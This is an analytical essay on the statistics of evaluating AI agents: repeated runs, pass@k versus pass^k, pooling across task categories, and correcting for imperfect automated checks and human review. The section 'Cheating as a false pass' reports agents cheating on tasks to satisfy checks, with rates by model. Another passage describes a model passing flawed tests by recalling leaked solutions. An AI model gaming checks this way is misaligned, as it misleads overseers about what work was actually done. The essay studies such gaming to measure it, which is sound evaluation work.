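*WatchPoint* (2026), which tests web development agents, shows the effect in small categories. It compares an agent working alone with one that gets feedback from a simulated user only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should match, apart from chance. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks passed in one setup and failed in the other, and 27 of 50 projects had a different pass rate. With a second model, one project went from 60% to 25%. If tasks changed independently at that model's average rate, a typical difference for a 20-task project would be about 8 points. The 35-point drop was the largest of 41, but it may also mean that tasks within a project tend to fail together.

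### When repeats are worth buying

When the set of tasks is fixed, the choice of tasks is no longer a source of error, so V drops out and the standard error becomes √(W/(MN)). For the eight tasks in the example, running each task ten times instead of once reduces the standard error from 11.7 points to 3.7. A team that wants to know whether an update made its agent worse on the team's own 60 bugs should therefore repeat those tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement on SWE-bench Verified at the 5% significance level, each agent needs about nine runs if the improvement is 2 points and 36 if it is 1 point. Nine runs would also be enough to detect a 10-point difference in a 20-task category.

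For a comparison on a single task, the most extreme case, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) estimates that it takes about six runs per configuration for at least 80% of the variance in average scores to reflect real differences between configurations.

Repeats also help when a team runs two agents on the same tasks to learn which is better on similar new ones. Comparing the agents task by task cancels out much of the task difficulty they have in common, but not the noise from separate runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that this noise was usually larger than the remaining noise from the choice of tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if their scores are treated as unrelated. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8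 points, and also averaging many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. The advice to prefer new tasks therefore applies much less to comparing two agents than to estimating one agent's pass rate.

Cost can also favor repeats. Suppose a new task costs C to write and check, and each run costs c. A budget then buys a number of tasks proportional to 1/(C + Nc), so the variance is proportional to (V + W/N)(C + Nc). This is smallest at

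N = √((W/V) × (C/c)).

If a task costs $500 to create and each run costs $5, the best choice in the example is about ten runs per task. For $11,000, the team could run 20 tasks ten times each and get a standard error of 7.4 points. If it ran each task only once, it could afford 21 tasks, and the standard error would be 10.0 points. If the tasks already exist, C is zero, and the team should run as many different tasks as it can before repeating any.

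### Passing once and passing every time

Repeats are unavoidable if the question is whether an agent is consistent. Two measures describe this for k attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. For a task with success probability q and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ and pass^k = qᵏ.

A category's pass@k or pass^k is the average over its tasks. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of passing each task in one category. In another, it always passes 70% of the tasks and never passes the rest. Both categories have a pass rate of 70%. In the first, pass@5 is 99.8% and pass^5 is 17%, while in the second both are 70%. Retrying failures would help in the first category but would waste money in the second.

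This is also why the calculation has to be done task by task. Putting the category's overall pass rate into the formulas would give the first answer even for the second category. If the agent passes c of its N runs on a task, the unbiased estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(N, k).

With eight passes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^5 on average.

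On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold had a pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 (at least one of five attempts succeeds) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (all five succeed) of 15.5%. Devstral-2, in another scaffold, had a pass rate of 63.5% and a pass@5 of 76.2%, but its pass^5 was 49.1%, so it passed only about half of the tasks reliably.

Pass@k is useful if something, such as a good set of tests, can pick out the successful attempt and if failed attempts do no harm. Pass^k matters more when nobody reviews the work. Princeton's *Key Findings* on agent reliability makes a similar distinction: moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose output people check, but not for an agent that handles customer service alone. It reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model tested.

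The measures can also show what kind of improvement an update brought. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on five kinds of business task, with about 100 tasks in each. The pass rate rose in all five, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. Overall, pass@5 and pass@20 didn't change significantly, but the estimates of pass^k increased. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes do.

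### What more tasks cannot fix

If an evaluator tests a model in only one or two scaffolds, neither repeating tasks nor adding new ones will show how the model would do in others. This limits model rankings, which Hardy and colleagues found much less reliable than rankings of complete agents. Their data include 30,859 runs, but the reliability figures come from only nine of the 22 benchmarks, each with two or three scaffolds.

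Model rankings are less reliable because of a third source of variance. Some models do particularly well in some scaffolds, and only testing more scaffolds averages this out. If A is the variance of lasting differences between models, B the variance from these model-scaffold matches, and s the number of scaffolds, then even unlimited tasks can't raise the reliability of a model ranking above

A/(A + B/s).

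On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, adding unlimited tasks would raise the estimated reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. The largest gain among the nine benchmarks was from 0.572 to 0.669, on a customer service benchmark with 50 tasks. These estimates are rough because there are so few scaffolds, and they also depend on which models are compared, since similar models are harder to rank. This ceiling on reliability doesn't apply to a company choosing a complete agent, because the scaffold is part of what it is buying.

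A reliable ranking doesn't guarantee a reliable pass rate. An unusually hard set of tasks can lower every model's score without changing their order. In the same data, Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. On several, the scores' reliability stayed near zero even as adding tasks made the rankings more reliable. This matters when comparing a category's pass rate with a fixed target, such as 90%, instead of with another agent's pass rate.

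## Can results from other categories make up for a small sample?

An agent that passes most documentation, refactoring and bug-fix tasks is unlikely to fail nearly every migration. Results from other categories can therefore narrow the range of plausible pass rates for a category with few tasks, as long as the categories resemble each other. When there are only a few categories, it is hard to work out how much weight to give the results from the other categories.

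An evaluator has three options. Estimating each category alone requires no assumption about how the categories relate, but it leaves the invented company's migrations with an estimate of 100% and a very wide interval. Merging all 91 routed tasks gives every category an estimate of 76%, with a Wilson interval of 66% to 83%. That interval is correct for migrations only if they have the same pass rate as everything else. The merged rate mostly reflects bug fixes, which make up two-thirds of the tasks. The third option, partial pooling, estimates each category partly from its own results and partly from the others, and relies more on the others when the category is small.

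### The pooling formula

The beta-binomial model is the simplest way to do this. It assumes that each category has its own true pass rate θ, and that these rates come from a shared Beta distribution with mean m and weight A:

θ ~ Beta(Am, A(1 − m)), S ~ Binomial(n, θ).

This shared distribution is the prior for each category. It has the same effect as adding A earlier tasks to the category's record, with a share m of them passed. After S passes in n tasks, the estimated rate is

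(S + Am)/(n + A) = w × S/n + (1 − w) × m, where w = n/(n + A).

Statisticians call the movement from S/n towards m "shrinkage". The flat prior for single categories is the special case with a mean of 50% and a weight of two tasks.

Suppose the company uses its overall routed pass rate, 76%, as the prior mean and gives the prior the same weight as 10 tasks. The estimate for migrations is then (3 + 7.6)/(3 + 10), or 82%.

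| Category (invented data) | Own pass rate | Weight on own rate | Pooled estimate | Interval with flat prior | Interval with pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | 95% | 67% | 89% | 76–99% | 75–97% |
| Bug fixes | 68% | 86% | 69% | 56–79% | 58–80% |
| Refactoring | 75% | 44% | 76% | 40–93% | 54–92% |
| Migrations | 100% | 23% | 82% | 40–99% | 57–97% |

Documentation now has the highest estimate, because 19 passes in 20 tasks are better evidence of a high rate than 3 in 3. The interval for migrations is about a third narrower, but it still includes rates below the rate for bug fixes.

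Some agent systems use this formula with fixed weights. *EvoSteer* (2026), which coordinates groups of agents, pulls each category's average towards the global average with a weight of two observations, and each task's average towards its category's average with a weight of half an observation. With a weight of two, the company's estimated pass rate on migrations would be 90% instead of 82%.

### When pooling reduces the error

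Pooling makes an estimate less sensitive to luck but biases it towards the prior mean. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), a system that tracks how often an agent's skills succeed, uses the same formula and describes the prior as a way to stabilize sparse evidence, with no guarantee of better performance. For a true rate θ, the average squared errors are

own rate: θ(1 − θ)/n

pooled estimate: [nθ(1 − θ) + A²(m − θ)²]/(n + A)².

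If the true rate for migrations is 76%, pooling cuts the typical error (the square root of these figures) from 25 points to 6. If the true rate is 30%, pooling raises the typical error from 26 points to 36. With three tasks and the prior above, pooling reduces the error whenever the true rate is between about 40% and 94%. Because that range is wide, pooling is a reasonable bet when the company knows little else about a category.

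### How much weight should the prior have?

The weight of 10 tasks was an assumption. Evaluators can instead estimate the mean and weight from the categories' results, a method called empirical Bayes. Under the model, the probability of S passes in a category of n tasks is

C(n, S) × B(S + Am, n − S + A(1 − m))/B(Am, A(1 − m)),

where B is the beta function. The method multiplies these probabilities across categories and finds the m and A that make the product largest. If the categories' rates differ much more than chance would explain, the best weight is small. If they differ no more than chance would explain, it is infinite, which amounts to merging them.

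For the invented table, the best fit is a mean of about 81% and a weight of about 14 tasks, which gives an estimate of 84% for migrations. But the results are only about 2.6 times as probable under this fit as under a single rate for all four categories. At the usual 95% level, the results are compatible with any weight from a little over one task to infinity. Across that range, the estimate for migrations falls from about 93% to 76%.

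The prior's weight depends on how much true rates vary between categories, and there are only four categories from which to estimate that, so adding more bug-fix tasks would barely help. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) estimated success rates for 100 candidate "skills", which are written instructions for an agent. Even with that many, they capped the prior's weight at 100, which keeps the estimates from merging completely. They also simulated skills that all had the same true success rate. Picking the best of the 100 skills for each task gave an estimate 3.3 to 3.4 points higher with the real skills than with the simulated ones, so the real skills did differ.

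A fully Bayesian analysis puts priors on m and A and averages over their plausible values. Its intervals therefore account for uncertainty in m and A, unlike those in the table, which treat 76% and 10 as known. But four categories provide little information about how much categories vary, so the result depends heavily on those priors. Repeating the calculation with several weights, such as 2, 10 and 50, is a sensible way to check whether the decision changes.

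### Tasks, categories and agents in one model

Often several agents have run the same tasks, some of them more than once. A mixed-effects logistic model can use all of these results together. It works with the log-odds of a pass, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, so adding effects never produces a probability below 0 or above 100%. A basic version is

log-odds = overall level + category effect + task effect + agent effect.

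The model assumes that each kind of effect follows a bell curve centered on zero, and it estimates the curve's width. It pulls poorly measured effects towards zero, as the beta-binomial model pulls small categories towards the prior mean. If other agents had failed the three migrations, the model would estimate that those tasks were hard, and passing them would raise its estimate of this agent's ability more. The task effect also keeps repeated runs of the same task from counting as new tasks.

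This basic version assumes that every agent has the same strengths and weaknesses. To allow for an agent that is unusually good at migrations, the model needs a separate effect for each combination of agent and category. Hardy and colleagues include such combinations in their analysis of agent leaderboards, where many pairings of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing. They warn that priors can produce estimates for comparisons with little data but can't connect parts of the data that have nothing in common. If one agent had run only migrations and another only bug fixes, the software would still print a comparison between them, but it would come mostly from the priors.

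### What pooling has gained over simple averages

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives a simulated example. Two models answer three question sets, with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model A has a true accuracy of 50% on every set, while model B has 52.5% on the smallest and 50% on the others. In the simulation, B answers 115 of the 200 questions correctly and A answers 100. They tie on the other sets. The bootstrap interval for A's average accuracy minus B's is −5.9 to +1.0 points, so it doesn't settle which model is better. The hierarchical model's interval is −2.1 to −0.3 points, which correctly favors B.

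I don't think this example is much evidence for pooling. The priors carry as much weight as about 4,000 questions per set and are centered on 50% for A and 52.5% for B, so they already favor the better model. With these priors, the interval would exclude zero even if B had scored the same as A on all three sets.

Longjohn and colleagues also applied both methods to a benchmark of 19 image tasks, each with at least 711 test images, using simulated answers that matched the published accuracies. The two methods gave nearly identical averages, and the Bayesian intervals were slightly wider. For this benchmark they used much vaguer priors, with an average of 10,000 for both the prior passes and the prior failures. These priors may be harmless with such large samples, but they would give the invented company's categories nearly the same estimated pass rate.

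*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework and software for hierarchical models, and recommends them especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Its first example has far more, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimates accuracies of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, almost the same as the simple averages. Its estimate of overall performance is midway between the two, whereas merging all the questions gives about 78% because most of them test reasoning. An evaluator could also correct for this imbalance by giving the two domains equal weight.

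Luettgau and colleagues note that their model's intervals are wider than the simple standard errors, and suggest that simple standard errors can lead to overconfidence. But they compare a 95% interval with a single standard error. An ordinary 95% interval for coding would be 44% to 50%, almost the same as their model's 44% to 49%.

Their third example uses GAIA, with four models and about 10 runs per task. Models tended to pass a given task every time or fail it every time. A beta-binomial version, which lets each task have its own success rate, predicted these results better than a plain binomial one, which supports modeling differences between tasks. None of the examples tests how accurate the pooled estimates are for a category with only a few tasks.

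The software, *HiBayES*, reads evaluation logs from Inspect, so a team that uses Inspect can try these models fairly easily, but it should check the priors first. In the first example, the prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. Near a pass rate of 76%, a spread of that size is less than 2 percentage points, which gives the prior as much weight as roughly 550 tasks. Three migrations are too few to override a prior that strong, though thousands of questions can.

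The paper treats two models' performance as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, which is also risky in small samples. Applied to categories, this rule would count refactoring as equivalent to bug fixes, even though the data are consistent with a refactoring pass rate anywhere from 54% to 92%.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), has clearer evidence of a gain. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and also ran simulations. When the mixed model's assumptions held, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. NIST acknowledges that the method needs more assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them. The narrower intervals are for whole benchmarks, so they don't show how well the method would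 work for a category of three tasks.

The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies. The table questions varied more in difficulty than the fallacy questions, but the models answered each one more consistently across attempts.

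Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, applied pooling to software agents. Their method uses earlier agents' results to estimate a new agent's score on a whole benchmark from 10% of its tasks. It groups tasks that exactly the same earlier agents passed and puts a Beta prior on each group's success rate, using a logistic model of the earlier results to set the prior's center. After each run, the method updates its estimates and chooses the next task to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Chen and colleagues tested it on four versions of SWE-bench, where they knew the full scores.

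| Average error in points | Simple average, random tasks | HSPR, random tasks | HSPR without uncertain group rates | Full HSPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lite | 6.6 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Verified | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Full | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Pro | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Using the earlier agents' results cuts the average error by about a third even when tasks are chosen at random, and choosing tasks adaptively nearly halves the remaining error. The uncertain group rates add an improvement of only 0.14 points on average (interval −0.01 to 0.30). Almost all of that improvement comes from SWE-bench Full, where groups average about eight tasks. Groups on Verified average just over one task, so there is little to pool.

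These gains over simple averages are large, but they require at least ten earlier agents with results on every task, so a company with one agent and three months of records can't expect similar gains. The test agents could also share models or scaffolds with the earlier ones, and Chen and colleagues say performance on very different agents is untested.

### What if a category really is unusual?

Pooling pulls a truly exceptional category towards the others, which is the main objection to it. Suppose the agent lacks the database access that migrations require and fails all three. The pooled estimate is still 7.6/13, or 58%. After ten straight failures it would be 38%. A manager who relied on the estimate could keep assigning migrations to the agent long after the engineers had stopped trusting that estimate.

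This objection is right about individual categories. Pooling is meant to reduce the average error across all categories, and it can do that while making the estimate for one of them worse. An engineer responsible only for migrations gains nothing from better estimates for refactoring. The bias from pooling shrinks as a category accumulates its own results, but people most want to use pooling when a category has few results.

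One remedy is to use a model that can predict each category's rate from features such as how long the work takes people or whether good tests exist, instead of using a single prior mean. The model then pulls the estimate for migrations towards the rate expected for work of that kind. Four categories are too few to estimate such relationships reliably, so the company would need outside data or a finer breakdown. The features also have to predict difficulty for agents. NIST found that question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for language models.

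Another remedy is a prior with heavier tails, which gives extreme rates more probability. For example, the company could give 90% of the prior probability to the distribution above and 10% to a flat one. After three failures in three migrations, the estimate would fall to 39% instead of 58%. After three passes it would be 81%, almost the same as before. The heavier-tailed prior pools ordinary results about as strongly, but surprising results change the estimate more. The 10% is a judgment, however, and four categories are too few to check it.

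Evaluators can also fit the model with and without pooling. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did this for five tasks that novices attempted with or without a language model, then chose a pooled model using cross-validation, which tests how well each model predicts results left out of the fit. Cross-validation would have little power to distinguish the models with the company's four categories, so the company should report both estimates. For migrations, it could write "3 of 3 passed; 82% after pooling, assuming a prior worth 10 tasks". Readers who know that migrations differ from the other categories can then disregard the pooled figure.

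### Selection shared by all the categories

Pooling doesn't remove selection that affects every category. The prior mean of 76% comes from tasks that team leads chose to give the agent, and so do the results it adjusts. Suppose their choices raise the routed pass rate 15 points above the all-task pass rate in every category. The pooled estimate is then

w × (own rate + 15) + (1 − w) × (prior mean + 15),

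which is exactly 15 points higher than it would be without selection. Changing the prior's weight makes no difference to this error, and more tasks chosen in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

If selection is stronger for migrations, pooling can reduce the excess by accident. If selection raises the migration pass rate by 30 points and the prior mean by 15, the pooled estimate would still be about 18 points too high. The company can't tell from the pass rates alone which of these situations it is in.

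Chen and colleagues could correct for a known choice of tasks because earlier agents had attempted every task. On SWE-bench Pro, they tested a method that runs the 10% of tasks whose past pass rates are closest to 50%. The simple average on those tasks differed from the full score by 22.8 points on average. A regression fitted to the earlier agents' results reduced the error to 3.4 points, using the same runs. The invented company has no agent's results for the 27 migrations that its team leads kept.

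## How do errors in the automated check change a category's pass rate?

An automated check sometimes fails correct work or passes incorrect work. Checks are more accurate for some kinds of work than for others, so an agent can have the same pass rate in two categories but be right much more often in one of them. Neither running more tasks nor pooling removes this error.

### From correct work to passes

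Let θ be the true success rate, meaning the share of runs that produce correct work. Suppose the check passes a share a of correct work (its "sensitivity") and fails a share b of wrong work (its "specificity"). Its two error rates are 1 − a, the share of correct work that it fails, and 1 − b, the share of wrong work that it passes. The observed pass rate p includes the passes of both kinds:

p = aθ + (1 − b)(1 − θ).

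Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + b − 1)/(a + b − 1).

Suppose an agent has a pass rate of 70% on both database queries and user interface changes, with 100 runs of each. The automated checks for both categories pass 95% of correct work. The check for queries compares the output with a known answer and catches 90% of wrong work, while the check for interface changes catches only 50%.

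| Invented example | Queries | Interface changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct runs | 71 | 44 |
| Correct runs that pass | 67 | 42 |
| Wrong runs | 29 | 56 |
| Wrong runs that pass | 3 | 28 |
| Observed pass rate | 70% | 70% |

The pass rate for queries is almost right, but only because the number of incorrect results the check passes is close to the number of correct results it fails. For interface changes, 28 of the 70 results that passed are incorrect.

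Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect check raises low success rates and lowers high ones. These errors cancel out when the true success rate θ equals (1 − b)/(2 − a − b), which is 67% for queries and 91% for interface changes. An agent that never got an interface change right would still score 50%, and one that always got it right would score 95%.

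Errors in the check also shrink differences between agents, multiplying them by a + b − 1. If an update raises the true success rate by 10 points, the pass rate rises by 8.5 points for queries but only 4.5 for interface changes. For interface changes, detecting the improvement takes about four times as many tasks as it would with a perfect check.

In a small category, a weak check can make the score almost uninformative. If the check for migrations catches only half of wrong work, an agent that gets every migration wrong still has a 12.5% chance of passing all three. The perfect record in the invented table could therefore come from an agent with a true success rate of zero.

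*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that judged customer transactions handled by deployed agents and caught about a fifth of the failure patterns. If such a judge caught a fifth of failures and never failed correct work, a 95% pass rate would correspond to a true success rate of 75%. The paper presents its corrections as rough illustrations because nobody had measured how often the judge failed correct work. It concludes more firmly that a near-zero failure rate from such a judge gives no information about the real rate.

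### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

A team can estimate a and b by having people grade some runs that the check has also graded. If they find m₁ correct runs and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁]/(a + b − 1)².

The first term is the usual sampling error from n automatically checked runs. The other two come from uncertainty about b and a. Dividing by (a + b − 1)² magnifies all three terms, and much more when the check is weak.

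| 95% margin, 100 checked runs (invented example) | Queries (71%) | Interface changes (44%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rates known exactly | ±10.6 points | ±20.0 points |
| 100 correct and 100 wrong runs graded by people | ±11.3 points | ±23.7 points |
| 20 correct and 20 wrong runs graded by people | ±14.0 points | ±34.9 points |

The uncorrected pass rate has a margin of only 9 points in both categories, but its interval is centered on the wrong number. With 20 human-graded runs of each kind, the corrected interval for interface changes runs from about 10% to 79%. Even unlimited further runs of the agent would only reduce the corrected rate's margin to 29 points, because they wouldn't improve the estimates of the check's error rates.

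Lee and colleagues simulated a check that passes 90% of correct work and rejects 70% of wrong work, with 1,000 automatic grades and 200 human ones. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few success rates where the errors happened to cancel. Corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

Resampling is another way to get the interval. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On a calibration set, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The analysis resampled the papers and drew new error rates 10,000 times, applied the correction each time and took the middle 95% of the results. This assumes the error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

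Human grades are sometimes better used on their own than to correct the automated check. Lee and colleagues compared the correction with a plain average of the same number of human grades. If a and b are equal, both have to be at least about 85% before the correction can have the lower variance. None of the seven language models they tested as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough. For interface changes, if people graded runs drawn at random, the corrected rate would have about three times the variance of the plain human average.

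### Combining a few human grades with many automatic ones

A method called prediction-powered inference starts from the human average and uses the check only to adjust it. People grade a random sample of runs. Let H be the share they accept, Pₛ the check's pass rate on the same sample, and P its pass rate on all the other runs. The estimate is

H + λ(P − Pₛ).

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the basic version, in which λ is 1. Suppose engineers grade 40 interface changes and accept 19, or 47.5%, while the automated check passes 30 of the same 40, or 75%. The check passes 70% of the other runs. The sampled runs seem to have gone slightly better than the rest, so the estimate falls by 5 points, from 47.5% to 42.5%.

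*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the check is biased, so λ can be chosen purely to reduce the variance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the best λ as approximately θ(1 − θ)(a + b − 1)/(p(1 − p)). For interface changes, this is 0.53, and the estimate becomes 45%. A useless check would get a weight of zero, leaving the human average unchanged, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction would divide by a + b − 1, which would be close to zero.

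According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), having many automatic grades reduces the number of human grades needed by roughly R², the squared correlation between automatic and human grades. R² is 71% for queries, so a team that would otherwise need 100 human grades would need about 29. For interface changes it is 24%, so the team would still need about 76. The formulas become unreliable below 20 human grades, so with only three migrations, the company should have someone review all three.

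The graded runs also have to be a random sample of the category. If engineers grade only the runs that users complained about, their sample will contain too much incorrect work, and the estimate will usually be too low.

### Would anyone merge the code?

METR has twice compared automated tests with human review. In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 runs by hand, one per task, and judged none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

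Three of those four implemented the main function correctly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing run mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took.

The check's error rates depend on what counts as correct. If working code is enough, 12 of the 15 runs were wrong and the tests caught 11 of them, or 92% (Wilson interval 65–99%). If the code has to be mergeable, all 15 were wrong and the tests caught 11, or 73% (48–89%). The projects have unusually high standards, so a company with looser standards might have accepted some of the four runs that passed the tests.

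The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is much stronger evidence. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing which patches came from a model. On average, the share of patches that passed the tests was 35 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers would have merged.

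Part of that gap is noise in the human judgments. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this 68%, so that 34% would count as 50%. After this adjustment, the gap was 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7, and roughly half of the passing patches would still not have been merged.

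The gap also differed by project. After the adjustment, it was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The difference between scikit-learn and pytest is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But each project had its own reviewers, with only one for pytest, and a strict reviewer would widen the gap just as weak tests would. Either way, subtracting the average gap of 24 points from every project's pass rate would leave the rate too high for pytest and too low for scikit-learn.

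The choice of check has an even larger effect on METR's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR considers the large gap robust, although the individual estimates are unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review, so these results don't show that the models couldn't write mergeable code. For a team that plans to merge an agent's first attempt, however, the maintainers' acceptance rate is the better guide.

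### Correct work that fails

Tests can also be too strict. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One imported a function by a name that the task statement never mentioned, so a sound solution with a different name failed.
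- In 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the statement didn't ask for. One statement described a single bug, while the tests also covered two others that the original developer had fixed at the same time.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. METR found far fewer errors of this kind when maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found valid work for only one. The two results are compatible because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have flawed tests, and METR's sample was small and not random (the Wilson interval for one in 27 goes up to 18%).

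Errors that fail correct solutions matter more as agents improve. A weak agent fails most tasks because its solutions are wrong, but if an agent does everything correctly, every failure comes from the check. Repeating the tasks doesn't remove these errors, because a test that requires an unstated function name will fail nearly every correct solution that doesn't use that name.

A model can still pass a task with flawed tests if it saw the answer in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes that the tests required but the task statement didn't mention. An agent that remembers the original solution can therefore pass flawed tests that another agent fails.

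OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were loose enough to pass incomplete work. The engineers named loose tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

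Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on this benchmark. If at least 27% of tasks are broken, then at least 7% of all tasks are both broken and passed, so treating every broken task as an undeserved failure would be a mistake.

In a small category, the number of broken tasks also depends on chance. If 30% of all tasks are broken and they are spread at random, a category of ten will contain one to five broken tasks about 92% of the time. This alone could easily put the pass rates of two equally difficult categories 20 or 30 points apart.

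### Cheating as a false pass

An agent can also satisfy a check without doing the work. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of the task or does something that the rules explicitly prohibit. If the check passes such a run, the result is a false pass, but how often this happens depends on the agent as well as on the check.

Agents differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. These rates are shares of all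 runs in Gray Swan's scenarios, so they can't be subtracted from a pass rate on other work.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how cheating affected the pass rates of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Cheating was involved in 37.1% of passes, and excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found much less cheating. One by NIST found it in 0.3% of the runs it examined. Audits can also miss cases, so AISI, which used a language model to look for cheating, describes its figures as lower bounds.

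Two equally able agents can have very different pass rates if one of them cheats. Suppose both get half of their tasks right, and the check passes 95% of correct work and catches 90% of honest mistakes. The agent that never cheats will have a pass rate of 52.5%. If the other cheats undetected on 40% of the tasks it can't do, its pass rate will be 70.5%.

### Can one correction serve several categories?

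Measuring a check's error rates once and applying them everywhere saves expensive human grading. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the share of correct work changes, as long as a and b stay the same. Fiedler tested whether they do by having two language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, grade answers to math and biology questions by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows a + b − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers equally often.

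| Subject and judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Math, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges graded biology less accurately than math, and within biology they graded Gemma 3 far less accurately than Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 in biology, but Mistral Large's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

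Prediction-powered inference, with a separate human-graded sample for each model, estimated that Gemma 3 was ahead by 14.9 points. The direction was right, but the estimate was about three times the true difference, which still fell outside the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when a judge is this poor, instead of looking for a better formula.

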